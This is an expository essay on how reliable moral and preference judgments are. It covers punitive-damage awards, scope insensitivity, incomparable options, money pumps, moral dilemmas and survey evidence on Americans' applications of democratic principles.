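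If moral judgments can be correct, at most one of two opposite verdicts on the same case is correct. A reversal rate of 14% therefore means that at least 7% of the verdicts were wrong, and some of the stable ones may be wrong too. Some philosophers would accept an error rate as high as 20%. Rehren objects that moral mistakes can lead to bad laws and even war, and compares our judgments to a box of 100 thermometers, 20 of which are inaccurate. We should not trust a thermometer picked from that box without some further check.

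### Turning outrage into dollars

Even if the same considerations came to mind every time, Ana would still have to turn her impression into an answer. She only has to know which side she is on to say yes or no. Naming a sum of money is much harder, as American juries find when they set punitive damages, which a defendant pays as punishment on top of compensation.

*Assessing Punitive Damages* (Sunstein, Kahneman and Schkade, 1997) reports a study of 899 people eligible for jury service. The technical version is *Shared Outrage and Erratic Awards* (1998). Participants judged companies whose products had injured someone. The researchers collected ratings of how outrageous each company's conduct was and how severely it deserved punishment, as well as how many dollars it should pay. They used the answers to estimate what different juries would decide, including juries that were all white, all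 black, all male, all female, all wealthy or all poor. These juries were likely to rank the cases similarly. People agreed far less about dollars, even when they agreed about how severe the punishment should be.

According to Sunstein and colleagues, the trouble is that jurors use a scale with no upper limit and no reference point. Psychologists who ask people to judge the loudness of tones sometimes provide a reference point, called a *modulus*, by playing one tone and telling listeners to call it 10. Without a modulus, each listener has to pick a starting number. Jurors have to pick one too, because the law bars lawyers from telling them what other juries have awarded.

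Suppose each juror forms a rating of the company's conduct from 0 to 6 and multiplies it by a private number of dollars. Two jurors give a severe case a 4 and a milder one a 2, but use different multipliers:

| Private multiplier | Severe case (rating 4) | Milder case (rating 2) |
|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | $200,000 | $100,000 |
| $500,000 | $2,000,000 | $1,000,000 |

The jurors rank the cases in the same order and agree that the more severe one deserves twice the penalty, yet one juror's awards are ten times the other's. If each case goes to a different juror, the company that behaved worse could pay $200,000 while the other pays $1,000,000. This is an example of the *translation problem*, the difficulty of turning a moral judgment into units such as dollars or years in prison. Jurors can have reasons for setting higher or lower awards. They may disagree, for instance, about how much money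 it takes to hurt a large company. But Sunstein and colleagues think that no agreed principle or shared intuition guides the conversion.

The study covers only product liability, and people may agree less about other subjects, such as racial discrimination. Exxon helped pay for the study while it was fighting a $5 billion punitive award over the *Exxon Valdez* oil spill, although Sunstein and colleagues state that the company is not responsible for their analysis or conclusions.

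Real awards also follow a pattern. The legal scholar Theodore Eisenberg and colleagues found that the compensation a jury awards helps to predict the punitive damages. In their reply, *Is Incoherence Outrageous?* (2002), Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues accept this, but point out that compensation explains only 46% to 47% of the variation, and only after researchers convert the awards to logarithms. In base 10, an award of $10,000 becomes 4 and an award of $1,000,000 becomes 6, which makes a hundredfold difference in what the defendant has to pay look modest.

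One proposed remedy is to ask jurors to rate a case on a limited scale, or to rank it among a set of standard cases, and then convert their answer to dollars with a formula based on data from the whole population. Jurors would make the moral judgment, and the same formula would set the amount for every jury. Someone would still have to decide whether the amounts were right, since a formula based on the public's average could set them too high or too low.

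The same caution applies to personal values. If Ana would want $500 to miss her mother's birthday and a colleague would want $5,000 to miss his mother's, we can't conclude that he cares ten times as much about his mother as Ana does about hers. He may just use larger numbers or need the money less.

### Cases judged alone and cases compared

Even on a limited scale, people have to decide what counts as a high rating. Someone who calls a mouse large is comparing it with other mice. *Predictably Incoherent Judgments* (Sunstein, Kahneman and colleagues, 2001) argues that people judge wrongs in a similar way, comparing each case with others in its own category. A fraud that is shocking compared with other frauds will outrage someone who judges it on its own, because she doesn't think of the violent crimes that would make it seem less serious.

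Suppose one charity asks Ana for money to help protect a colony of puffins and another asks for money to buy hearing protection for factory workers. If the requests arrive in different weeks, she may give more for the puffins, because they rank high among the animals she worries about, while damaged hearing ranks low among threats to health. If the requests arrive together, she may decide that people's hearing matters more and want to switch the amounts. Sunstein and colleagues call such a change a *judgment reversal*. They count separate judgments as coherent if each still makes sense to the person when she considers them together.

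In a test on punitive damages, people judged cases that involved different kinds of harm. They ranked cases involving the same kind of harm consistently, but their judgments shifted when they had to compare cases involving different kinds. Such comparisons typically raise the awards for the more prominent kind of harm, such as bodily injury. The amounts people say they would pay to protect public goods shift in a similar way.

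Eisenberg and colleagues looked for the effect in real trials. A jury usually sees one case, whereas a judge sees many kinds over a career, so the theory predicts that judges will treat bodily injury more severely, relative to other harms, than juries do. Relative to compensation, juries' punitive awards were about the same whether or not the case involved bodily injury, while judges' awards were much higher when it did. This is only indirect evidence for the theory. Judges differ from juries in other ways, and Sunstein and colleagues admit that they know of no direct evidence that judges compare across categories without prompting.

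The legal scholar Mark Kelman questions the importance of coherence across categories and argues that people may often judge better without a global view. Suppose Ana has set aside $100 for her brother's birthday present, then reads an appeal for malaria nets and cuts the present to $20. Her new decision takes more into account, but it is not obviously closer to what she values. Almost any present looks frivolous beside a child's death, and the comparison may have made her forget why she wanted to give her brother something special.

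Sunstein and colleagues reply that Kelman's arguments do not conflict with their findings. But their case for reform assumes that incoherence in punishments is a form of injustice, which they call self-evident. This is plausible, since a defendant can complain if he pays more than someone who did worse. It is harder to apply to Ana's spending, because nobody has a similar complaint if her presents and donations don't fit one scale. The puffin case is different because Ana herself wants to switch the amounts once she sees them together.

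Laws that seem incoherent may also have an explanation. In an example from an exchange between Sunstein and colleagues and the legal scholar Cary Coglianese, federal law fines people $20,000 for injuring birds and employers $10,000 for dangerous working conditions. These fines might make sense if state law also punishes the employers, or if officials catch a larger share of offending employers. Sunstein and colleagues agree, but doubt that lawmakers considered such factors when they set the real penalties. They also reject Eisenberg's suggestion that a badly incoherent legal system would be close to collapse. They argue that people do not naturally look for coherence, so incoherence embarrasses officials when someone points it out but rarely causes outrage.

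### Two thousand birds or two hundred thousand

Governments sometimes need a dollar value for something nobody buys or sells, such as the survival of wild birds. In a *contingent valuation* survey, researchers ask people how much they would pay for it. The best-known objection to these surveys comes from a study William Desvousges and colleagues published in the early 1990s. Migrating birds were dying in uncovered ponds of waste oil, and nets over the ponds could save them. The researchers told one group that the nets would save 2,000 birds a year, another 20,000, and a third 200,000. On average, the groups offered $80, $78 and $88 respectively.

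If people valued every bird equally, the group that read about 200,000 would have offered 100 times as much as the group that read about 2,000. Its average was only 10% higher. Economists can express the sensitivity as an elasticity, which would be 1 if payments rose in proportion to the number of birds and 0 if they did not rise at all:

log(88/80) / log(200,000/2,000) ≈ 0.02

Nobody has to value birds in proportion to their number. Ana might care mainly that the species survives, or feel that she cannot afford more than $80 however many birds are dying. But such reasons seem unlikely to fully explain a figure so close to 0. Economists call this pattern *scope insensitivity*.

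Either step could produce this result. Kahneman suggested that a question like this makes people imagine a single exhausted bird, its feathers soaked in oil, and that their feeling about this image determines what they offer. The number of birds then adds little to their impression. Each person also saw only one of the numbers. With no other number to compare it to, people may think either 2,000 or 200,000 sounds like a lot of birds, so they would translate similar impressions into dollars.

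Defenders of the method blame the study's design. The questionnaire also described the birds as a share of the population, which was "much less than 1%", "less than 1%" or "about 2%" for the three groups. Someone who noticed these shares could reasonably think the programmes differed little. The researchers also recruited people in shopping malls, where respondents may have answered quickly. In 1993, a panel of experts led by the economists Kenneth Arrow and Robert Solow advised the US government that such surveys could produce useful estimates under strict conditions. It recommended interviewing people in person, asking them how they would vote on a programme with a stated cost, and testing whether their answers depended on the programme's size. The economist Richard Carson later reviewed studies that compared separate groups and reported that most found sensitivity to scope.

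Gregory, Lichtenstein and Slovic, in *Valuing Environmental Resources*, list other criticisms of contingent valuation, including that it measures people's intentions rather than their behavior, and that questionnaires leave out important information. They describe a reply much like the panel's: the method can give valid estimates if the survey meets certain conditions.

The better surveys show that the bird study does not represent every survey of its kind. But a survey can pass a scope test if people reliably offer more for a larger programme, even if only slightly more. If one group offers $80 to save 2,000 birds and another offers $95 to save 200,000, we can infer that people want to save more birds, but not how much a bird is worth to them.

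### What carries over from one format to another

The order in which a person ranks similar cases often survives a change of format, and there is a simple mathematical reason for this. Let *u*(A) and *u*(B) be the strength of Ana's reaction to two cases, and suppose that she reacts more strongly to A. Let *f* turn reactions into ratings and *g* turn them into dollars. If both functions are increasing, then:

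*f*(*u*(A)) > *f*(*u*(B)) and *g*(*u*(A)) > *g*(*u*(B))

A ranks above B in both formats, whatever *f* and *g* are. But the sizes and distances can differ greatly between formats, so the level of an answer in one may be a poor guide to its level in the other. For example, the jurors who gave the same ratings used different multipliers.

The argument assumes that *u* stays the same, but sometimes the question changes it. This may be why some people in Slovic's review chose cleaner air but put a higher price on the computer. Asking for a price could make them think more about what they would normally pay for each, and air has no market price. Comparing cases from different categories can also change *u*, as with the puffins and the factory workers. Rankings are therefore most reliable when the cases are of the same kind and the question formats draw attention to the same features.

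Noise can also swap two cases that a person values almost equally, so a single reversal proves little. We need assumptions about the noise to tell whether a difference between choices and valuations shows anything more. *Measuring Economic Preferences in the Presence of Noise* (2026) sets out several tests, each of which jointly tests such assumptions and the hypothesis that preferences are stable. If noise affects choices and valuations identically, people should choose a sum of money over an item exactly as often as they value the item below that sum. With weaker assumptions, the two rates can differ. But if preferences and noise are both symmetric, and the noise is independent of the preferences, most people should still choose a sum above the average valuation, though noise can shrink that majority. If most people choose the item instead, either their preferences are not stable across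 the two formats or one of the assumptions is wrong.

To learn what Ana thinks about telling patients of mistakes, the hospital would do better to have her rank several kinds of mistake by how important they are to disclose, and to ask again a few weeks later. Suppose she puts a wrong dose well above a late meal both times, but her ranking of a misplaced blood sample, which did no harm, changes. The hospital can rely on her ranking of the wrong dose above the late meal more than on any single number she gives. It still has to find out whether she is undecided about the blood sample or has different things in mind each time it asks.

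## When there is no exact ranking to report

If Ana keeps changing her answer about the misplaced blood sample, she may have no exact ranking to report, though the hospital may assume that she has one and is reporting it badly. If she has none, "I can't rank them" is accurate, and a firmer answer would be less so. Philosophers often discuss this possibility using choices between careers, and Ana faces such a choice.

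### A pay rise that settles nothing

Ana has looked into both the nursing job (A) and the finance post in a vaccination programme (B), and prefers neither. To check whether she finds them equally good, suppose the nursing salary goes up by $500 a year, and call the improved job A⁺. She prefers A⁺ to A, because it is the same job with more money. But she still doesn't prefer A⁺ to B, and the decision feels as hard as before.

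If A and B had been equally good in her eyes, the rise should have settled the matter. Write ≻ for "is better than" and ∼ for "is exactly as good as":

if A⁺ ≻ A and A ∼ B, then A⁺ ≻ B

Ana accepts that A⁺ is better than A but not that A⁺ is better than B, so she can't consistently accept that A and B are equally good. The philosopher Ruth Chang named this the *small-improvement argument*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Incommensurable Values* describes Joseph Raz's version, in which the choice is between a successful career as a lawyer and one as a clarinettist.

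A much larger rise would lead Ana to prefer the nursing job. Suppose we keep the finance job, B, fixed and compare it with nursing jobs that differ only in salary. Ana prefers B when the nursing salary is lowest and prefers nursing when it is highest. If exactly one salary in between left her without a preference, the nursing job at that salary would be as good as B. But she still has no preference after a $500 rise, so there must be a range of such salaries.

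Such a zone can arise in a simple model. Suppose nursing scores 8 for contact with patients and 2 for preventing disease, while the finance post scores 2 and 8. Ana has no exact weights, but she is sure contact deserves between 40% and 60% of the total. The rise adds half a point.

| Weight on contact | A | A⁺ | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 4.4 | 4.9 | 5.6 |
| 60% | 5.6 | 6.1 | 4.4 |

If Ana prefers one job to another only when it scores higher on every weighting she allows, she prefers A⁺ to A but has no preference between B and either of them. Nursing would need a rise worth more than 1.2 points to beat the finance post on every weighting. *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (Nielsen and Rigotti, 2022) describes a model of this type by Robert Aumann, which replaces a person's single scale of value with a set of scales. The model reproduces Ana's pattern of preferences, but it doesn't explain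 why she has a range of weights instead of one.

### What might be true inside the zone

Raz's explanation is *incomparability*. Neither job is better and they are not equally good, so Ana's ranking has a gap, and she describes it correctly when she says "neither". Raz thinks some gaps are even part of what we value. Many people would be indignant at being offered a large sum to leave their spouse for a month, and he traces this partly to the idea that companionship and money can't be ranked. He doesn't mean that companionship is worth more, because then anyone who took the money would be acting against reason. If he is right, leaving the question about missing her mother's birthday blank may have been a complete answer from Ana. Chang objects that this account seems to make incomparability depend on which social conventions a person takes part in.

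Chang accepts the small-improvement argument but denies that it shows the options are incomparable. She thinks two options can be *on a par*, a fourth relation besides better, worse and equally good. In her example, neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative than the other, and their fields are too different for them to be equally creative, yet we can compare them. She imagines a series of sculptors, each slightly less creative than the one before, from Michelangelo down to someone clearly less creative than Mozart. Mozart is comparable with that last sculptor, and if a small difference in one respect can't make comparable things incomparable, he is also comparable with every other sculptor in the series, including Michelangelo.

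We can apply the same argument to Ana's row of nursing jobs, starting from a salary so low that the finance post is clearly better. But this kind of reasoning is risky. It also seems to show that no amount of sugar can sweeten coffee, since adding one grain never turns unsweetened coffee into sweet coffee. Someone who finds Chang's steps convincing still has to explain why they are safer than the steps with the sugar.

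Raz and Chang disagree about whether Ana can choose rationally if the jobs are incomparable. Chang holds that a choice is rational only if some positive relation between the options justifies it. She counts parity as such a relation, so on her view Ana can justifiably take either job. If the jobs were incomparable, Chang would say no choice between them could be objectively rational. Raz thinks Ana can rationally choose either job even then, because she has good reasons for each and neither is worse.

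John Broome instead explains such cases by *vagueness*. "Better" has borderline cases, as "bald" does. In the borderline zone, it is neither true nor false that A is better than B, whereas on Raz's view it is false. Espinoza argues in *The small improvement argument* (2008) that we can't use the argument to distinguish these situations. Ana says that A⁺ is not better than B, but she may be entitled to say only that it is not clearly better. Her real ranking would then resemble the model above, in which each weighting is one permissible way to make "better" exact.

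Broome goes further and argues that vagueness leaves no room for incomparability. His argument rests on a principle about comparisons to which other philosophers have published many counterexamples. Wlodek Rabinowicz, who also doubts the argument, shows in *Incommensurability and Vagueness* how one formal model can include both vagueness and incomparability. Allowing both seems sensible for Ana's row of salaries, because even if some jobs in the middle are truly incomparable with the finance post, it would be strange if the range of such jobs ended at an exact dollar.

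The remaining explanation is *ignorance*. Donald Regan, as described in an earlier edition of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, holds that if we have described two things fully enough, either one is better or they are precisely equal. Judgments about careers involve many considerations, so we can easily get them wrong. On this view, Ana is mistaken if she concludes that neither job is better. One may be better by $8,000 a year, and she hasn't worked out which. That would explain why $500 leaves her as puzzled as before.

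### Trading in a circle

Some theorists think that a rational person can't have gaps in her ranking, because someone could use them to take her money. Let A⁻ be the nursing job with slightly worse shifts, so that Ana prefers A to A⁻ but can't rank either against B. She starts with A and receives these offers in turn:

1. Swap A for B. She has no preference, so she may accept.
2. Swap B for A⁻. Again she has no preference, so she may accept.
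3. Pay $100 to swap A⁻ for A. She prefers A, so she accepts.

Ana has the job she started with and is $100 poorer. If the offers continue, she can repeat the cycle and lose more money, which is why philosophers call this a *money pump*.

The money pump works less reliably on people whose preferences have gaps than on people whose preferences are circular. Someone who prefers A to B, B to C and C to A wants to make every trade in the circle. Ana may make the first two swaps, but she could equally well refuse them. Still, a theory that permits each step permits her to lose money for nothing.

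She can block the pump by adopting a rule never to trade for something worse than an option she has already had. Once she has held A, she must refuse A⁻, so she stays in the finance post and keeps her $100. She can follow this rule without filling the gap in her ranking.

But the rule makes her choices depend on her past. A colleague with the same values who started in the finance post could accept A⁻, while Ana could not, although both face the same two jobs. An observer who sees her turn down A⁻ may also wrongly conclude that she prefers B to it. As she turns down more offers this way, her behaviour may look more and more like that of someone with a complete ranking, but that apparent ranking will depend partly on the order of the offers.

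The rule also seems too strict if she changes her mind. Suppose that after a year in finance she comes to think nursing is clearly better, even with the worse shifts, and A is no longer available. The rule would keep her in finance. Broome's version avoids this. He thinks that a person who chooses law over music also chooses law over any worse career in music, and should normally stick to that choice. But she may switch if she disowns the earlier decision, even if she ends up worse off than she could have been. He finds her puzzling only if she endorses both decisions at once.

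Other replies rely on what careers are like. Someone who keeps switching never really has either career, and choosing nursing may lead Ana to appreciate it more and see the finance post differently. Chang thinks that when options are on a par, a person can create a new reason for one of them by committing to it. These replies work less well for two paintings that Ana can't rank, because she could swap them every week without spoiling either.

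Gaps also cause trouble when there is only one decision. In an example adapted from Caspar Hare, a fair coin decides which job Ana gets. Under plan X, she gets nursing on heads and finance on tails, with a $500 rise either way. Under plan Y, she gets finance on heads and nursing on tails, with no rise. X looks better because it gives her the same chance of each job and more money. But however the coin lands, she can't say that X turned out better, because she can't rank either job with the rise against the other without it. Hare recommends X. The rule about past options doesn't help here, because Ana has no past options.

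*Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (2023) proves that another pair of attractive principles conflict once a person has enough gaps in her preferences. Negative Dominance allows her to prefer one gamble to another only if she prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Independence requires her to keep the same preference between two gambles when each is mixed, in the same proportion, with the same third gamble. The paper accepts gaps and Negative Dominance and rejects Independence, a basic assumption of standard expected utility theory. So accepting gaps may be reasonable, but it requires revising part of the theory of choice under risk.

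### Experiments that let people be unsure

Most choice experiments give participants no way to report that they are unsure which option they prefer. *On preference imprecision* (Cubitt, Navarro-Martinez and Starmer, 2015) describes one that did. Participants at the University of Nottingham compared lotteries with sums of money that rose in steps of 50p. For each sum, they could mark that they were sure they preferred the lottery, sure they preferred the money, or not sure. For example, someone offered a lottery with a 60% chance of £35 and a 40% chance of £17 might be sure she prefers the lottery to £23 or less, sure she prefers £27 or more to the lottery, and unsure in between. Participants also had to mark the point at which they would switch from the lottery to the money if forced to choose.

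The analysis covered 79 people and 33 lotteries, though each person saw only some of the lotteries. On average, 87% of those who valued a lottery reported an unsure range. The ranges were narrower when one outcome was nearly certain. When participants valued 14 of the lotteries again, their ranges did not tend to narrow or widen. Lotteries with wider ranges also had more variable switching points.

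Participants earned nothing for reporting a range accurately, so some may have marked one because they thought they were expected to. That would not easily explain why the ranges followed the structure of the lotteries so closely. Cubitt and colleagues point out that people might be unsure for at least two reasons. They may know that their answers vary from one occasion to the next, or they may lack decisive grounds for either answer. Only the second reason resembles the gaps Raz describes. The ranges also did little to explain the familiar ways people depart from expected utility theory, so imprecision is not a general explanation for inconsistent choices.

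Nielsen and Rigotti gave participants a reason to admit when they didn't know which option they preferred. In online experiments, over 1,300 people compared gambles on whether a dictionary's word of the day would be a verb. The researchers used the answers to estimate each person's preferences, and paid that person according to what the estimate predicted they would choose in a question they never saw. If participants said they didn't know which gamble they preferred, the estimate would ignore that comparison.

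In the main sample, 39% did this at least once, but it happened in only about 3% of all comparisons. When the researchers made the options more complex and ambiguous, 76% did it at least once. These figures are lower than the 87% in Nottingham, partly because each lottery there came with a long list of sums, and being unsure about one row was enough to produce a range.

Nielsen and Rigotti conclude that people reported gaps mostly because they were unsure how much risk they wanted to take. Doubt about the dictionary did not seem to be the reason. Of the people who were certain how likely a verb was, 36% still reported a gap, compared with 43% of those who were not. When the researchers told people the exact probability, just as many reported a gap. If Nielsen and Rigotti are right, more information about the gambles would not have helped people decide.

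Results from other experiments differ on how common gaps in people's preferences are. In *Revealed preferences under uncertainty* (2019), Cettolin and Riedl found that about half of their participants behaved consistently with a model of incomplete preferences. But Bouacida found that allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more of people's choices than the classical model did, and that indifference was widespread. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports both gaps and circular preferences in the same data, and notes that the usual theories each allow for only one of the two.

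### A missing ranking or an unknown one

The reports in these experiments don't show that a ranking is missing, because people give similar reports when they don't know a fact that determines the ranking. Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025), in *Difficult Decisions*, asked 218 people to bet on which of two shapes was larger. One shape was larger, and everyone would rather bet on the larger shape, so a correct ranking existed. For each shape, participants stated what chance of winning the prize they would accept in place of the bet, as a single number or a range. They could also choose between the two bets or let a random draw decide.

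People gave at least one range in 41% of rounds and left the bet at least partly to chance in 63%. In about 32% of the rounds left to chance, the person valued both bets at exactly 50%, which is consistent with indifference. Another 38% were consistent with a complete ranking that includes a taste for hedging, as when someone spreads her bets to avoid being entirely wrong. The other 30% fit neither explanation, and Halevy and colleagues take them as signs that people could not rank the bets.

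Having to combine two lengths to compare areas made people more unsure than comparing one. A pair of squares and a pair of rectangles had almost identical areas, and people picked the larger shape about equally often, 58% of the time for the squares and 55% for the rectangles. But they valued both bets at 50% half the time with the squares and only 18% of the time with the rectangles. They gave ranges more often with the rectangles (54% of the time, versus 32% with the squares). Ana's jobs differ in many more ways, so she could well feel unable to rank them even if Regan is right that a ranking exists.

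A small bonus helps to separate some of the cases. Suppose Ana has two sealed envelopes and thinks each is equally likely to hold more money. If someone adds a dollar to one of them, she still doesn't know which holds more, but she will take the one with the extra dollar. With the jobs, a $500 bonus didn't give her a preference, so she doesn't think each job is exactly as likely as the other to be better. But she may not know which job is better and also be unable to say how likely each is to be better, like the people who gave ranges for the rectangles. In that case, the bonus wouldn't give her a preference either.

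A better test is to give Ana more information, for example through a week on a ward and another in the programme's office. If she has a ranking but doesn't know it, she should reach the same answer whichever week comes first. If she ends up preferring whichever job she tried last, she is probably forming a preference as she goes. If she has learned all she reasonably could and still can't choose, the case that she has no ranking is stronger, though Regan could always reply that Ana has overlooked something.

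A forced choice removes most of this evidence. If a form offers only "nursing" and "finance", Ana will tick one of them whether she finds the jobs equally good, can't rank them or needs to know more. When Nielsen and Rigotti made people choose in every comparison, their choices were circular far more often, and gaps and indifference explained about a third of these circular choices. Almost all participants (95%) also chose at least once against a strict preference they had stated when they were free not to answer. Some of these reversals must be noise, but they were most common on the questions that other people had declined to answer. Miguel Costa-Gomes, Carlos Cueva, Gerasimou and Tejiščák (2022) ran experiments with real goods and likewise found that people's choices were generally more consistent when they could pay a small cost to put off choosing.

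Better forms can at least separate "either will do" from "I can't decide". In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) showed 138 people 50 menus of gift cards and let them pick as many items from each as they liked. Anyone who picked a whole menu got a random item from it, which was a risk only for someone with a favourite. *Eliciting and Distinguishing Between Weak and Incomplete Preferences* (Gerasimou, 2026) adds a version in which people could avoid or delay a choice at a small expected cost. A complete ranking best explained the choices of 33% of participants, and an incomplete ranking best explained those of 22%. None of the models fitted the remaining 45% or so well.

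If Ana's form had these options, she would probably not tick both jobs and have one picked at random, and she might pay a little to wait. Those choices would rule out indifference between the jobs. To learn whether waiting could help her, someone would have to ask what she expects to find out in the meantime.

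## How general principles collide in a particular case

Ana can put off choosing between two jobs, but she has less time to decide when her brother asks for a favour. He has falsely told an employer that he spent a year in the hospital's accounts office, where she works, and he wants her to confirm it when the employer phones that afternoon. Ana believes that people should always tell the truth and that family comes first.

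### Two principles and three facts

Neither principle mentions brothers or references. To get an instruction from either, we have to read it as a rule and add some facts. Suppose "always tell the truth" means that Ana ought never to assert what she believes is false, and "family comes first" means that she ought to help any relative who needs it. Three facts matter:

1. Her brother needs her help to get the job.
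2. He never worked in the accounts office, and she knows it.
3. She can help him only by confirming that he did.

The rule about truth and fact 2 imply that Ana ought not to confirm the job. The rule about family and fact 1 imply that she ought to help her brother. By fact 3, she can't help him without confirming the job. If we assume that a person who ought to do something also ought to do whatever it necessarily involves, then Ana ought to confirm the job. She therefore has one obligation to confirm it and another not to.

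The conflict would disappear if any one of these facts were different. If her brother had worked in the office, she could help him by telling the truth. If the employer would accept an honest account of his character, she could help him without mentioning the office.

As with the phone call about her brother's sick days, these instructions don't contradict each other by themselves. To derive a contradiction, we have to add that no act is both required and forbidden:

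if O(C), then it is not the case that O(not C)

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on moral dilemmas considers this a better argument against dilemmas than the one that relies on "ought" implying "can", because its assumptions are harder to give up. Even E.J. Lemmon, who believed in dilemmas, thought that a logic of obligation without this last assumption would contain only truisms and paradoxes. Believers in dilemmas more commonly reject the step from O(H) to O(C). Ana could likewise say that she ought to help her brother, but that it doesn't follow that she ought to do whatever that takes. She would avoid the contradiction but still be unable to do everything she ought to.

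### A world in which nobody asks

Ruth Barcan Marcus's 1980 test counts a set of rules as consistent if people could always obey all of them in at least one possible world. Ana's rules pass, because in some worlds no relative ever needs a lie. "Say something every day" and "never speak" fail, because nobody could obey both in any world. McConnell (1988) notes in *Interpersonal Moral Conflicts* that the test mirrors the usual definition for sentences, which are consistent if they could all be true together. Rules that pass may still be impossible to obey together in our world, just as consistent sentences may not all be true in it.

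The test is very lenient. "Give a reference to every relative who asks" and "refuse a reference to every relative who asks" also pass it together, because nobody breaks either rule in a world where no relative asks. Likewise, in standard logic, "all unicorns are white" and "no unicorns are white" are both true if there are no unicorns. So when Ana's principles pass the test, she learns little about how well they will serve her in a world where relatives do ask.

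According to Greenspan (1983), Marcus thinks a moral code can still be an adequate guide if it includes a second-order principle of avoiding situations in which the other principles conflict. Ana could follow this principle by telling her brother never to name her as a referee again, which would be sensible but too late for this afternoon's call. The principle also can't prevent every conflict. A doctor may have two patients who need her equally and be able to save only one, through no fault of her own.

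A fixed ranking of the principles would settle the call, but Ana may not have one. If she always put truth before family, she would refuse to confirm the job. But she might well lie to hide her brother from someone who meant to kill him, so she doesn't put truth first in every case, and she may not always put family first either. Ranking also can't help when a principle conflicts with itself. In William Styron's novel *Sophie's Choice*, a guard at a Nazi camp makes a mother choose which of her two children will live, and both will die if she refuses. "Family comes first" gives her the same reason to save each child. Philosophers who deny that moral dilemmas exist reply that she is required only to save one child or the other, just as someone who can reach only one of two drowning people does no wrong by saving either.

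McConnell distinguishes conflicts within one person from conflicts between people who follow the same moral theory. In his example, Sally and Frank have each promised a daughter the same kind of doll, and the only shop that sells it has one left. Each ought to buy it, but they can't both do so. Similarly, if another applicant's sister also puts family first, she and Ana can't both get their brothers the job. McConnell thinks conflicts between people cause less serious problems for a moral theory than conflicts within one person. They don't show that Ana's own values conflict, because each sister could follow her principle if the other weren't competing with her.

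### What voters in two cities accepted

Political theorists in the 1950s often claimed that a democracy cannot survive unless nearly everyone agrees on its basic principles. Prothro and Grigg (1960), in *Fundamental Principles of Democracy*, tested whether Americans agreed by randomly sampling 1% of the registered voters in Ann Arbor, Michigan, and Tallahassee, Florida. Both were academic communities with many highly educated voters, which should have made agreement easier to find.

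Interviewers first asked voters whether they agreed with five general statements: democracy is the best form of government; public officials should be chosen by majority vote; every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy; the minority should be free to criticise majority decisions; and people in the minority should be free to try to win majority support. Between 94.7% and 98.0% agreed with each.

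Prothro and Grigg then derived a "democratic" answer to each of ten more specific statements. On some of them, most voters in one or both cities gave the opposite answer:

| Specific statement | Democratic answer | Where most voters gave the opposite answer |
|---|---|---|
| Only well-informed people should vote in a city referendum | Disagree | Tallahassee |
| Only taxpayers should vote in a referendum on tax-supported projects | Disagree | Both cities |
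| White people should not let a legally elected Black mayor take office | Disagree | Neither |
| People should not let a legally elected Communist mayor take office | Disagree | Both cities |
| The American Medical Association has a right to try to get doctors to vote as a bloc | Agree | Both cities |
| A person may give a speech against churches and religion | Agree | Neither |
| A person may give a speech for government ownership of railroads and big industries | Agree | Neither |
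| A Communist may give a speech for Communism | Agree | Tallahassee |
| A Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor | Disagree | Neither |
| A Communist should not be allowed to run for mayor | Disagree | Both cities |

Agreement did not reach 90% on any of the ten, in either city or in the two combined. On six of them, voters in both cities were closer to an even split than to unanimity.

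Education affected voters' answers more than income or city did, and highly educated voters gave the most democratic answers to every question. Prothro and Grigg attribute this to their better understanding of what the general principles logically imply. But education can't fully remove the inconsistency, since 75.8% of highly educated voters in Ann Arbor and 81.5% in Tallahassee still wanted only taxpayers to vote on tax-supported projects.

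*Consensus and Ideology in American Politics* (McClosky, 1964) used a larger, national sample and also found that support for democratic ideals tended to weaken when people had to apply them. We can't use the percentages from Ann Arbor and Tallahassee to judge present opinion, because they describe two cities during the Cold War and before the civil rights laws of the 1960s. But we can still use them to see what such a survey can show about individuals.

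### How many people must hold both views

A group can give conflicting answers even if each member's answers are consistent. If 60% of people accept a principle and 40% reject something that follows from it, the 40% could be exactly the people who don't accept the principle.

When both shares are large, however, they have to overlap. Let *a* be the share who accept the principle and *b* the share who reject its application. The share who do at least one of these is *a* + *b* minus the share who do both, and it can't exceed 1. Therefore:

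share who do both ≥ *a* + *b* − 1

Consider the highly educated voters in Ann Arbor. We know that 75.8% of them would let only taxpayers vote on certain projects. Suppose that at least 94.7% of them also agreed that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence policy. Then the least share who held both views is:

0.947 + 0.758 − 1 = 0.705

So at least 70.5% of them held both views. The share can't have been above 75.8%, because no more than that wanted to restrict the vote.

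Applying the 94.7% figure to the highly educated in one city is an assumption, because it is the lowest level of agreement among voters generally. Prothro and Grigg do say that agreement on the general principles held across communities and levels of education. Even if only 85% of this group had accepted the principle, at least 60.8% would have held both views.

The same calculation applies to the 42.0% of Tallahassee voters who said a Black person should not be allowed to run for mayor. If 94.7% of voters thought people in the minority should be free to try to win majority support, at least 36.7% held both views. We can learn little from the calculation when an opinion is less common. If only 5% of voters had wanted to ban a speech, all of them could have been among the few who rejected the general principle.

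### Whether holding both views is a contradiction

Prothro and Grigg argue that letting only taxpayers vote in a referendum on tax-supported projects is inconsistent with the unqualified principle that every citizen should have an equal chance to influence government policy. People who don't pay taxes are citizens, so under that principle they should be allowed to vote too. Prothro and Grigg grant that there may still be good arguments for restricting the vote.

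Few voters can have meant the principle without qualifications. Children are citizens, so it would also give five-year-olds a vote on the water budget. Anyone who accepted the principle but thought this absurd must have had some limit in mind. We can't tell from the survey whether a voter who would exclude non-taxpayers had a different limit in mind, such as that the people who pay for a project should decide on it, or had no limit in mind and didn't notice the conflict.

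Some of the derivations are doubtful too. A voter might object to doctors voting as a bloc because it would give them more than an equal chance to influence policy. Prothro and Grigg would count her answer as undemocratic even though she was applying their own principle. McClosky suggests that no element of democratic ideology can be enforced absolutely without infringing others. Someone who would bar a Communist from becoming mayor may fear that he would abolish elections. But Prothro and Grigg deliberately asked only about generally approved activities, such as speaking and seeking office, so a voter who cites this fear is adding something that the question didn't include.

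The wording may also have exaggerated the gap. The democratic answer was to agree with all five general statements but to disagree with six of the ten specific ones. People who tend to agree with whatever an interviewer reads out would therefore seem to support democracy in general and oppose it in particular cases. This tendency can't explain the answers about the doctors or the Communist's speech, where the democratic answer was to agree.

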